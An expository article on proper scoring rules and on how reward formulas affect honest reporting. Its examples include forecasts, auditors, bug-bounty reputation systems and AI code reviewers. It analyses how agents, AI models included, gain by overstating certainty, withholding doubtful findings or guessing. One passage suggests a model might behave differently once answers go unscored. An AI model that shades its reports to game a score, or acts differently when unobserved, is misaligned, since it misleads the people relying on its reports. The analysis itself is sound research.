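# Incentive-compatible scoring for agents rewarded on the accuracy of their reports

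## Honest reports and proper scoring rules

Incentive-compatible scoring means designing rewards so that a person or system supplying information does best by being honest. A weather service wants to know how likely rain is, and a factory owner wants to know which machines are probably faulty. Neither can observe what its sources believe, so it can only compare their answers with what later happens and base a reward on the comparison. The formula for that reward strongly affects whether sources report honestly. Sources rewarded for the share of their warnings that prove right have a reason to hold back doubtful ones, and sources rewarded for a reviewer's approval have a reason to please the reviewer. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they train models on scores of this kind.

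The mathematics of scoring rules began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He proposed a score for probabilities that would remove this temptation. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy treated the problem as one of payment. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that he had asked how to pay a weatherman so that he would report his actual subjective probabilities.

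### Honest, true and accurate

The agent, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system, makes the reports and earns the reward. The principal chooses the scoring rule and uses the reports. The agent's belief, which the principal cannot see, is the probability the agent assigns to a claim. A report is honest when the stated probability equals that belief.

Honesty in this sense differs from truth and from accuracy. An agent that believes a pump has a 30 per cent chance of being faulty, and says so, is honest whether or not the pump is faulty. If the same agent says the pump is certainly faulty, and it is, the claim is true but the report is dishonest. Accuracy is how close the reports come to what happens, usually over many cases, and an honest agent can be inaccurate. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half the occasions to which the forecasters had given a probability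 of 0.8 or more, though they may well have believed every number they wrote down.

Suppose an auditing agent has inspected a plant and suspects six faults. It believes the faults are real with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. In plants like this one, a tenth of the things an auditor might suspect are faulty, so without a report, the principal would assign each a probability of 0.1, the base rate. The principal wants the agent to report all six probabilities unchanged, because 0.95 may justify stopping a machine today, while 0.3 may justify only a second look next week. The sixth probability equals the base rate, so reporting it gives the principal no new information.

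### Why distance from the outcome is a bad score

Penalizing an agent by the distance between its report and the outcome can reward it for overstating its certainty. Under this rule, an agent that reports probability $r$ loses $1-r$ if the fault is real and $r$ if it is not. For the third fault, the agent's belief is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it loses 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.7 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.42. If it reports 1, it loses nothing with probability 0.7 and 1 point with probability 0.3, an average of 0.30.

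For a belief $p$ the expected loss is

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)r = p + r(1-2p),$$

which is a straight line in $r$. The best report therefore sits at one end: 1 for any belief above one half, 0 for any belief below it. (At exactly one half, every report costs the same.) The auditing agent would report 1, 1, 1, anything at all, 0 and 0. It would expect to lose 1.35 points over the six faults, against 1.795 for honesty, and the principal could no longer tell the 0.95 from the 0.7.

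The linear score, which gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurs, still rewards misreporting when there are more than two outcomes. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a forecaster who believes the chances are 70 per cent sun, 20 per cent cloud and 10 per cent rain. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject the linear score for the same reason, "despite its intuitive appeal".

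### Strictly proper scores

The principal needs a rule whose expected score peaks at the belief. Write $S(r,1)$ for the points that a report $r$ earns when the claim is true and $S(r,0)$ for the points when it is false. Higher is better. An agent with belief $p$ expects

$$p\,S(r,1)+(1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

The rule is strictly proper if, for every $p$ from 0 to 1, this quantity is largest only at $r=p$. Many authors would call a rule that always gives a score of zero proper, because no report does better than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because every report does equally well. (Neyman uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.) The zero-one score, which gives one point when the outcome that the report made likelier occurs, is also proper but not strictly proper. An agent with belief 0.7 gets 0.7 points on average by reporting 0.7, and the same by reporting 0.51 or 1.

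The Brier score and the logarithmic score are much better known than other strictly proper rules. The Brier score, or quadratic score, is minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which is $-(1-r)^2$ if the claim is true and $-r^2$ if it is false. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, which is $\ln r$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-r)$ if it is false. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain and counted them as a penalty, so his figures are twice these with the sign reversed. Most recent papers also count penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), so readers have to check whether a higher number is better in each source.

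The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. The expected score is

$$-p(1-r)^2-(1-p)r^2,$$

and its derivative with respect to $r$ is $2p(1-r)-2(1-p)r = 2(p-r)$. That is positive while the report is below the belief, zero when they are equal and negative above, so the honest report is the only maximum. For the logarithmic score the derivative is $p/r-(1-p)/(1-r)$, which also vanishes only at $r=p$.

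The expected points for the third fault, with belief 0.7, come out as follows:

| Report | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Under the linear score, an agent that believes an event has a probability of 0.7 can raise its expected score by reporting a higher probability, all the way up to 1. Under the Brier score, it loses an expected 0.04 whether it overstates or understates the probability by 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, it loses an expected 0.15 for the overstatement and 0.08 for the understatement, and the penalty is unlimited if it reports an outcome as certain and is wrong. Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself", and he thought forecasters would learn this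 quickly.

### Savage's representation and the price of a misreport

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single construction yields them all. It is named after the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery, who proved a rigorous version, also credit McCarthy's 1956 paper.

Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an agent that honestly reports its belief $p$. For the Brier score, $G(p)=-p(1-p)$, which is 0 when the agent is certain ($p=0$ or $p=1$) and falls to −0.25 at $p=0.5$. If we fix a report $r$ and let the belief vary, the expected score of that report is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores weighted by the belief. Under a strictly proper rule, this line touches $G$ where the belief equals $r$ and lies below $G$ everywhere else. Since this holds for every $r$, $G$ is strictly convex.

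The construction also runs backwards. Draw any strictly convex curve $G$ over the interval from 0 to 1, draw the tangent at $r$, and read off its height at the two ends:

$$S(r,1)=G(r)+(1-r)\,G'(r),\qquad S(r,0)=G(r)-r\,G'(r).$$

These two heights are the scores of a strictly proper rule. If $G(p)=p^2-p$, they are $-(1-r)^2$ and $-r^2$, which is the Brier score again. If $G$ is the negative of Shannon's entropy, $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, they give the logarithmic score.

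The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected price of a misreport. An agent that believes $p$ and reports $r$ forgoes

$$D(p\,\|\,r)=G(p)-G(r)-(p-r)\,G'(r)$$

points on average. Mathematicians call this quantity the Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is simply $(p-r)^2$, which is where the 0.04 in the table comes from. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. Savage showed that for yes-or-no claims a price that is the same in both directions, from $p$ to $r$ and from $r$ to $p$, has to be a multiple of the squared distance, so the Brier score is in effect the only symmetrical choice.

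Neyman points out that the divergence also measures what information is worth to the agent. If the auditing agent had known only the base rate, it would have reported 0.1 for all six faults. Given its actual beliefs, the expected Brier score of those reports is worse than that of its honest reports by $0.85^2+0.8^2+0.6^2+0.4^2+0.2^2+0^2$, or about 1.92 points. The first fault contributes 0.72 of that total, and the sixth contributes nothing.

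The choice between proper scoring rules depends on where $G(p)$, the expected score of an honest report, curves most. A small misreport lowers the expected score by about half of $G''(p)$ times the square of the error. For the Brier score, $G''$ is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at one half and about 101 at one in a hundred. A principal who needs to tell a very unlikely disaster from an extremely unlikely one therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, as Neyman advises. Its drawback is that an agent who reports zero for an event that then happens scores negative infinity, which no number of good reports can offset.

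### Payment for a person, training for a model

A human auditor knows the formula, works out what each report would earn and chooses accordingly. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, states the honesty result for an agent that maximises its expected score, as this auditor does. Real people fit this model only loosely. McCarthy suspected that society often works better than such theory predicts, because people want to do what others expect of them, apart from the pay.

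The reward for a model in training is a score, not a payment. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program uses a formula to score it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model doesn't need to know the formula, because the formula determines the direction of the update. For a yes-or-no claim, that direction is easy to compute.

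Suppose the model puts probability $r$ on "fault" and $1-r$ on "no fault", draws one of the two as its answer, and gets 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If faults of this kind are real with frequency $p$, the average reward rises with $r$ at the rate $2p-1$. At $p=0.7$ the rate is 0.4 whatever $r$ already is, so the pressure continues until $r$ reaches 1. This is the linear score over again, with the same slope and the same end point. Now subtract from each reward the probability that the model had given to the answer it drew, and treat the result as a fixed number in the update. The slope becomes $2(p-r)$, the derivative of the Brier score, and the pressure stops at 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) and *SanSi* (2026), two papers on models that choose among fixed options, both give this identity. (They have "half the Brier gradient", because they sum over all the options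 as Brier did.)

In three training runs of the *SanSi* model, the corrected reward gave calibration errors (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064. Ordinary supervised training gave 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079, at nearly the same accuracy. So a reward on sampled answers can replace a direct score. The comparison did not test the plain 1-or-0 reward, which *Narrow Decision Models* predicts, on mathematical grounds, will cause overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that write an answer and a confidence, by adding a Brier term to the reward for being right.

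A trained model may not be a score maximiser. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that we shouldn't expect policy-gradient training to produce one. On this view, reward shapes the network during training, but the finished network may not seek it. If so, the claim that a model is honest because honesty maximises its expected score is false for most models.

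This seems right, and the theorem still holds, because it only states where the expected score is highest. A person who wants points seeks that maximum deliberately, while gradient updates move a model towards it without anyone having to want anything. Under a strictly proper score, the updates push the report towards $r=p$, and under the linear score they push it towards 0 or 1, whatever the model is like inside.

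The calculation doesn't settle what a given model ends up doing. Training may stop short of the peak, and $p$ is a frequency among cases that the network can tell apart, which may differ from anything worth calling the model's own belief. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that models with quite different motivations can all behave in ways that training rewards. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can turn into radically different behaviour in deployment. A model with a settled habit of stating its belief and a model that works out what the scorer will reward could look the same while someone scores every answer, but might behave differently once some answers go unscored.

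### What the theorem takes for granted

The honesty result rests on six conditions, and ordinary arrangements break all of them at one time or another.

- Every claim gets a score. An agent that may keep quiet can choose its claims instead of shading its probabilities.
- The principal sees the true outcome. If the score uses a reviewer's verdict instead, the best report is the probability that the reviewer will say yes.
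- The agent has no other stake in what it reports. Small stakes are enough to do damage, because the Brier price is so flat near the honest report: shading a probability by 0.05 costs 0.0025 points.
- The report does not change the outcome. A warning that gets a machine repaired can remove the very fault it predicted.
- The agent cares about expected points, and not, say, about avoiding a bad day. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, note that the theoretical methods for recovering people's beliefs depend on strong auxiliary assumptions.
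- The agent's belief is a single number.

### Beliefs that are not a single number

An auditor may believe only that the chance of a fault is between 0.5 and 0.7. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, represent such a belief as a set of probabilities and ask whether any score can make the agent report the whole set. Under the Brier score, 0.5 is a better report than 0.7 if the chance is 0.5, but the order reverses if the chance is 0.7, so the auditor has no basis for choosing between them.

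Singh and colleagues call a score for sets proper if the true set does at least as well as any other report under every probability in the set. They prove that only a constant score, one that ignores the report, meets this condition, so no strictly proper score of this kind exists. The convex curve $G$ shows why. An agent with the precise belief 0.6 must do at least as well by reporting 0.6 as by reporting "anywhere from 0 to 1". An agent with no idea of the chance must do at least as well by reporting "anywhere from 0 to 1" as by reporting 0.6, even if the chance is 0.6. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score at 0.6, and the same argument applies at every other probability. But the expected score of any one report is a straight line, so $G$ would have to be that line, and because a straight line has only one tangent, all reports would receive the same score. Seidenfeld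 and colleagues (2012), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) and Schoenfield (2017) had reached related impossibility results, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concluded that scores for imprecise beliefs can reward false precision.

Singh and colleagues propose that, before the agent reports, the principal announce how it will turn a reported set into a decision, for instance by averaging over the set or preparing for the worst case in it. The principal then pays the agent a share of what the decision earns, which gives the agent a way to compare reports. But no rule that respects the cases where the whole set agrees makes the full set the only best report, because the agent can often do as well by naming the single probability that the principal would have ended up using. The principal therefore announces only a lottery over ways of weighting the set and draws one after receiving the report. If every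 weighting has a chance of being drawn, and the principal's best action differs for each probability, the honest set is the only best report.

For example, suppose the Brier score replaces the principal's earnings. The auditor reports two end points, and the principal draws a point uniformly at random between them and scores it. An auditor who believes "0.5 to 0.7" but reports only the midpoint, 0.6, is right about the average draw but wrong about nearly all the others. The expected loss is $0.2^2/12$, or about 0.003 points, so the incentive to be candid about ignorance is real but very weak.

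Oddly, the scheme also requires the agent to judge its own prospects with whatever weights the principal happens to draw, applying them to its belief as well as its report. An auditor with no view between 0.5 and 0.7 has no obvious reason to refuse these weights, but the payment does not force it to use them. The proof does not cover an auditor who privately prepares for the worst whatever the principal announces.

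## Precision as a measure of trust

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if every claim gets a score. In practice, auditors, analysts and security researchers choose which of their suspicions to report, and the principal often judges them by precision, the share of their reports that turn out to be correct. Rewarding precision encourages agents to withhold anything they are unsure of, even though precision is easy to compute and sounds like a measure of reliability.

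### How the doubtful findings disappear

Suppose the principal trusts the auditing agent in proportion to its precision, and the agent may report as many or as few of its six suspected faults as it likes. The expected precision of a set of reports is the average of the agent's beliefs in them. If it reports all six, that average is 3.45/6, or 0.575. If it reports only the top two it is 0.925, and the first fault alone gives 0.95. (In a single plant the actual share will jump about, but over many plants like this one it settles near these figures.)

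The arithmetic is the same for any agent. If it has already reported $k$ claims with average belief $m$, adding one with belief $p$ changes the expected precision to

$$m+\frac{p-m}{k+1},$$

which is an improvement only if $p$ is greater than $m$. Neither the base rate nor the cost of a missed fault appears in this formula. The third fault is seven times as likely as the base rate, and the principal would surely want to hear about it, but an agent that has reported the top two would lose 0.075 of expected precision by mentioning it.

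| Faults reported | Expected precision | Expected faults left out | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.575 | 0 | 0.73 |

An agent that reports only two faults leaves 1.6 of the expected 3.45 unreported. A minimum standard discourages fewer reports than a contest for the highest precision, but it still discourages those further down the list. If the principal demands a precision of 0.8, the agent stops after three reports, because a fourth would lower its precision to 0.76. The agent could also pad the record with trivial faults. Reporting with certainty one burnt-out bulb that anybody can see would raise the average enough to include the fourth finding, and four such bulbs would allow the fifth.

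The principal can't detect any of this from the precision figure. An auditor who noticed only the two clearest faults has the same record as one who noticed all six and withheld four. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, explains this using the idea of a retention policy, the rule by which a reviewing system decides which findings to keep. The reported error rate is the fraction of kept findings that are wrong, so dropped findings aren't counted. Kwon points out that dropping findings raises precision only if the dropped ones are more likely than the rest to be wrong. Any agent with a rough sense of its own uncertainty can choose findings that meet this condition. Kwon traces the point to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

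### What recall and the F-score repair

Measuring recall, the share of real faults that the agent reported, as well as precision can reveal withholding, but the principal has to know about faults that nobody reported. This is possible in a test with planted faults, but a working plant usually has to audit a random sample of what went unreported. Rewarding recall alone creates the opposite problem to rewarding precision alone, because an extra report can never lower recall and the agent therefore has an incentive to report everything it can think of.

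The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of correct reports divided by the number of reports plus the number of real faults. The last column of the table uses expected counts and assumes that the plant has no faults beyond the six suspects. With this score, the agent does best by reporting four suspects, a clear improvement on reporting one.

The agent still has a reason to hide the fifth finding. One more report adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and an expected $2p$ to the numerator, so it helps only if $p$ exceeds 0.41, half the agent's current F-score. A weaker auditor with an F-score of 0.4 would report anything above 0.2, including the finding at 0.3 that this agent hides. The cut-off depends on how well the agent is doing elsewhere, when it ought to depend on how much harm a missed fault would do. The F-score also counts reports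 without using their probabilities, so the principal still can't tell the finding at 0.95 from the one at 0.5.

### Scoring a report against what the principal already knew

Kramer and Rosenthal (2009), in *A Reputation System for Uncertain Assertions*, sought to replace accuracy rates for analysts, including military ones, who attach probabilities to their claims. They argued that accuracy rates compare analysts fairly only if all of them handle equivalent cases, and that analysts who can choose when to make a prediction will avoid unlikely events and stick to "sure things", which are of little use. For example, a claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is always right but gives the principal no information, while a warning of a one-in-ten chance of a terrorist attack may be very informative even though it will usually prove wrong.

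They set six requirements for a better payoff:

- A higher stated probability earns more if the event happens and less if it doesn't.
- Repeating the principal's baseline earns exactly zero.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- It does not use the true probability, which nobody knows.
- No single report can win or lose an unlimited amount.
- Giving a fault a probability of 0.8 pays the same as giving its absence 0.2.

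The ordinary Brier score fails only on the baseline. The logarithmic score fails on unlimited losses too, and Kramer and Rosenthal discarded a part-linear, part-logarithmic rule partly for that reason. Their choice was a quadratic payoff. For a report $r$ and a baseline $b$, the agent receives

$$2(1-b)(r-b)-(r-b)^2 \quad\text{if the claim is true,}$$
$$-2b(r-b)-(r-b)^2 \quad\text{if it is false.}$$

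They obtained these formulas by solving a differential equation, but a shorter derivation starts by rewriting them. The first equals $-(1-r)^2+(1-b)^2$ and the second equals $-r^2+b^2$. The payoff is therefore the Brier score of the report minus the Brier score the principal would have got from the baseline. The agent can't influence the baseline's score, so subtracting it doesn't change the agent's best report.

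For an agent with belief $p$, the expected Brier score of a report $r$ falls short of the honest one by $(p-r)^2$, and that of the baseline by $(p-b)^2$. The expected payoff is the difference:

$$(p-b)^2-(p-r)^2.$$

An honest report makes the last term zero, and the agent expects $(p-b)^2$, the squared gap between its belief and the baseline.

For the fifth fault, the agent's belief is 0.3 and the baseline is 0.1. If the fault is real, an honest report earns $2\times0.9\times0.2-0.04=0.32$ points. If it isn't, the report loses $2\times0.1\times0.2+0.04=0.08$. The expected gain is $0.3\times0.32-0.7\times0.08=0.04$, so the agent should report the fault even though it thinks the fault probably isn't there. Reporting 0.6 instead would turn the expected gain into an expected loss of 0.05. These expectations are calculated from the agent's own beliefs, and an honest agent with inaccurate beliefs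 can lose points steadily. If faults it puts at 0.3 are real only a tenth of the time, it loses 0.04 points per report on average.

Kramer and Rosenthal tested the payoff on a simulated bag of weighted coins, with a baseline of 0.5 and 500 trials. An analyst who knew each coin's true bias earned about 0.083 points per coin, one who always answered 0.5 earned nothing, and one who guessed at random lost about as much as the first earned. They also simulated citizens reporting fires, with 30 per cent of the citizens hostile and willing to send false reports. Adding the reputation system cut false alarms by 95 per cent and raised overall performance from 0.73 to 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. However, they reported no run with a plain accuracy rate in place of the quadratic payoff, so much of the gain may have come from keeping a record of who had lied before.

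### Adding the points up or averaging them

An agent's total over all its reports is the sum of these payoffs. Since $(p-b)^2$ is positive whenever the belief differs from the baseline, every informative finding raises the expected total. If the payoffs are averaged instead, an informative finding can lower the expected score.

| Faults reported | Sum of expected points | Average per report | Sum after a charge of 0.05 per report |
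|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

The sum rises until the fifth fault and then stays level. The average, like precision, is highest with one report and falls with each additional one, because a finding raises the average only if its expected payoff is above the current average. A principal can therefore adopt a strictly proper score and still encourage the withholding it was trying to stop, if it displays each agent's mean score on a dashboard.

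People use averages because sums look unfair to an agent that has had fewer cases. An average can keep the incentives of a sum if the principal fixes the list of items in advance and counts an unreported item as a report of the baseline. The unreported item then scores zero but stays in the denominator, so the average is the sum divided by a constant, and the agent can't improve it by withholding reports. Kramer and Rosenthal suggest assigning cases at random to stop analysts from picking favourable ones, which also stops them from choosing the denominator.

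Agents are harder to compare when they have different opportunities to earn rewards. In one example, two doctors read scans for the same disease. One sees every patient, and the other gives second opinions only on patients the first already suspects have it. The first doctor can earn more because her readings move the probability further from its starting point. A raw total would therefore make her look better even if both were equally skilled.

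### Flooding

If every informative finding raises the sum, an agent has a reason to send many barely informative ones. A suspicion at 0.12 against a baseline of 0.1 adds 0.0004 points, but a thousand of them add 0.4, ten times as much as the finding at 0.3, and the principal has to read them all.

A bad baseline makes this far worse. When the principal's prior is unknown, Kramer and Rosenthal set it to 0.5 by default. In a plant where a tenth of the bolts are faulty, an auditor could then report 0.1 for every bolt without inspecting any of them and earn $0.4^2=0.16$ points per bolt. The principal would be rewarding the auditor for repeating the base rate. So a principal who uses a baseline-relative score needs to choose the baseline carefully.

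For reports that do carry a little information, the simplest reply is a fixed charge. If each report costs the agent $c$ points, it reports only when

$$(p-b)^2>c,$$

that is, when its belief differs from the baseline by more than $\sqrt{c}$. A charge of 0.05 puts the cut-off at about 0.32, so the agent reports four faults and drops the fifth, as the last column of the table shows. A charge of 0.02 would put it at 0.24 and let the fifth through. The charge is the same whatever probability the agent states, so it affects whether to report and leaves the honest number as the best one to give.

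The principal now decides how doubtful a finding has to be before it isn't worth reading, and can set the charge to match the effort of reading. This works well only if the points reflect the value of the information. A 0.3 chance that a boiler will explode should earn more than a 0.3 chance that a lamp will fail, so Kramer and Rosenthal multiply each score by a utility weight. With a weight of 10, the boiler finding earns 0.4 points, well above the charge. The scheme also discourages agents from reporting that a part is sound. With a baseline of 0.1, certainty that a part is sound earns at most 0.01 points before weighting, so the agent has no incentive to report it if the charge is higher. Perhaps that is fine for routine parts, but the weight would have to be large for any part the principal is seriously worried about.

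A cut-off based on costs can also be used when reports don't state probabilities. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tuned an AI system that comments on proposed changes to software. It treats a finding as worth showing if the chance that it is correct, times the cost it saves, exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If catching a real bug saves 10 units, checking costs 1 and a false alarm does 1 more unit of damage, the finding's probability of being correct must be above 2/11, or about 0.18. This cut-off doesn't depend on how good the agent's other findings are, unlike those that precision and the F-score create.

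### Points and thresholds in bug bounties

Bug-bounty platforms, through which companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws, have used both sums and averages. HackerOne, one of the largest, describes a running total on its *Reputation* page. A researcher gains 7 points for a report that the company resolves, loses 5 for one that it closes as "not applicable" and 10 for spam, and gets 0 for one marked "informative". If every report ended as either resolved or not applicable, reporting a finding with belief $p$ would earn $12p-5$ points on average, so a researcher would gain by reporting anything above 0.42. The auditing agent would send in four of its six faults. Bounties add at least 10 more points, which would lower the cut-off to about 0.23 and make the fifth worth sending too.

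HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* explained that the running total sometimes let quantity obscure quality. HackerOne therefore added Signal, the average reputation per report on a scale from −10 to 7. On the same simplified outcomes, the auditor would have a Signal of 6.4 if it reported only its first fault, 6.1 if it reported the top two and 1.9 if it reported all six. The platform calculates Signal only after more than three closed reports, so nobody can rely on a single success. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* page compares two researchers with 141 reputation points each, Alice with a Signal of 4.6 and Bob with 2.09, and suggests that Bob adjust the way he reports. He could check his findings more carefully, but he could also send fewer doubtful ones.

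Some details soften this pressure. Signal ignores duplicates, reports that the researcher withdraws and reports marked informative. When HackerOne revised its formulas, it said in *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements* that it wanted to give researchers "peace of mind" about informative reports. Thresholds can also be mild. Node.js, an open-source software project, began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports in a month. If every unsuccessful report counts as not applicable, that threshold corresponds to a precision of one half, which the auditor would meet even with all six faults. Researchers below the threshold could still reach the security team another way.

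According to HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, the share of reports that led to a fix rose from 14 per cent to 20 per cent after the platform introduced reputation, and to 23 per cent after it limited how many reports low-reputation researchers could send. These figures measure precision. HackerOne didn't give the number of valid reports before and after, so the improvement could have come from better work, from fewer bad reports, or from researchers keeping good but uncertain findings to themselves. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* recommends the strictest threshold to companies that prefer fewer reports of higher quality, which at least acknowledges that volume will fall.

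*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models researchers who divide their time between looking for flaws and checking the ones they have found. With a bounty for valid reports and no penalty for invalid ones, they do no checking. An accuracy threshold makes them check, which leaves less time for discovery and so reduces the number of valid reports as well as invalid ones. In a numerical example with two kinds of researcher, one better at checking than the other, the best accuracy threshold raised the company's net benefit by 31 per cent, the best limit on the rate of reports by 13 per cent and the best deduction for each invalid report by 52 per cent. The deduction did better than the threshold because it let each researcher choose how much to check, while the threshold pushed them all towards the same standard.

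These percentages depend on functions that Laszka and colleagues chose for illustration, and the model leaves out the behaviour at issue here, because its researchers always report a finding they haven't checked. I still think the comparison modestly favours prices over thresholds. Prices can keep too many people away, though. Laszka and colleagues say this is why nobody adopted an earlier proposal by Schechter, which would have made testers pay the cost of processing their reports.

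It is also unclear how much researchers care about these scores. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), participants rated platforms' reputation systems the second least important feature, although some valued their standing because it brought private invitations. An agent that doesn't care about its precision has no reason to withhold reports to protect it.

Bounty programmes have a serious problem with floods of reports, because submitting a report now takes almost no effort but reading one still does. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl permanently closed its bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5 per cent. In March 2026, HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because the volume was overwhelming the people who had to sort the reports.

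### Silence and inability in AI code review

Missing reports are easier to see with AI code reviewers, which read a proposed software change and comment on likely defects, because researchers can test these systems on changes with known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 174 such changes. The best found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1 per cent, but 78.0 per cent of its comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments alone would have thought it quite dependable.

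*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in two set-ups and compared its comments with 1,505 that experts had verified.

| Set-up | Comments made | Matched an expert's | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |

The first set-up's precision is nearly five times as high as the second's, but it matched 134 fewer of the experts' comments. Both precision figures are probably too low, since a sound comment that no expert had made counts as wrong. OpenCodeReview includes a filter that deletes comments contradicted by the code change. Kwon observes that this filter keeps no list or count of its deletions, though its instructions include a warning that removing a correct comment destroys a real finding without anyone learning of it.

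Withholding does not explain every missed defect. The two set-ups also differ in the tools they give the model and in how they divide up the files. In another of Li and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 27.8 per cent and a recall of 4.9 per cent in Codex, against 32.1 and 15.5 per cent in OpenCodeReview. If Codex had only withheld more comments, its precision should have been higher. Its lower precision and recall suggest that it was worse at finding defects. By contrast, when Pereira and colleagues had four models criticise and revise their own reviews, detection and usefulness both rose for every model.

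The clearest evidence of withholding comes from giving the same model different instructions. Trębacz and colleagues varied a reviewer's instructions from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. Its recall fell as its precision rose, so the model could find some of the defects that it left out under the stricter instructions. OpenAI deliberately accepted a modest loss of recall, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool, which then catches no defects.

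Very low recall is harder to interpret. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested three agents on changes to instruction files, which set out how coding agents should behave in a project. The agents raised only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, even with the whole project available to them. Yang and colleagues call this structural blindness. Inability seems the likelier explanation for most of the missed concerns, but we can't rule out from recall alone that an agent noticed a problem and thought it not worth mentioning.

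In an early version of the test in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026), the prompts told AI auditors that exactly one record or step was defective, although some cases contained two violations. The auditors usually reported one of the two, and correcting the answer key afterwards couldn't show whether they had missed the other or had followed the prompt. Xue then built new cases with zero, one or two violations and a prompt that allowed several findings. Recall was still lower with two violations than with one in five of six comparisons, so the old wording can't have been the whole explanation. The auditor that most often named both violations had a precision of only 0.149 and reported faults in 98 of 100 clean cases, behavior that a reward for recall alone would encourage.

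A more direct test would be to plant faults, let the agent report freely, and then ask it how likely each planted fault and several sound parts are to be faulty, using a strictly proper score. If it gives 0.5 to a fault it had left out and much less to the sound parts, it can recognise the fault, and its reporting rule probably explains the omission. If it gives both the same low probability, a better reward for reporting won't help. The question might prompt the agent to look harder, so the test would somewhat overstate how much it had been withholding.

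## Scoring answers, abstentions and stated confidence

Scoring agents on precision encourages them to withhold answers. A principal can prevent this by fixing the list of questions and counting every one. Most exams and most tests of AI models work this way, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The auditor that stayed silent to raise its precision would lose points under this rule. But the rule also encourages guessing, because an agent with almost no idea of the answer does better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

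### Why guessing pays

Suppose the principal asks the auditing agent six questions with one right answer each, such as which valve caused a leak, and the agent's best answers have the same chances of being right as its suspicions had: 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer with belief $p$ earns $p$ points on average and a blank earns none, so the agent should answer all six, for an expected 3.45 points. A second agent with the same knowledge that leaves a blank whenever its belief is below 0.75 expects only 1.85 points. It also expects only 0.15 wrong answers, compared with 2.55 for the first agent, but a wrong answer scores the same as a blank.

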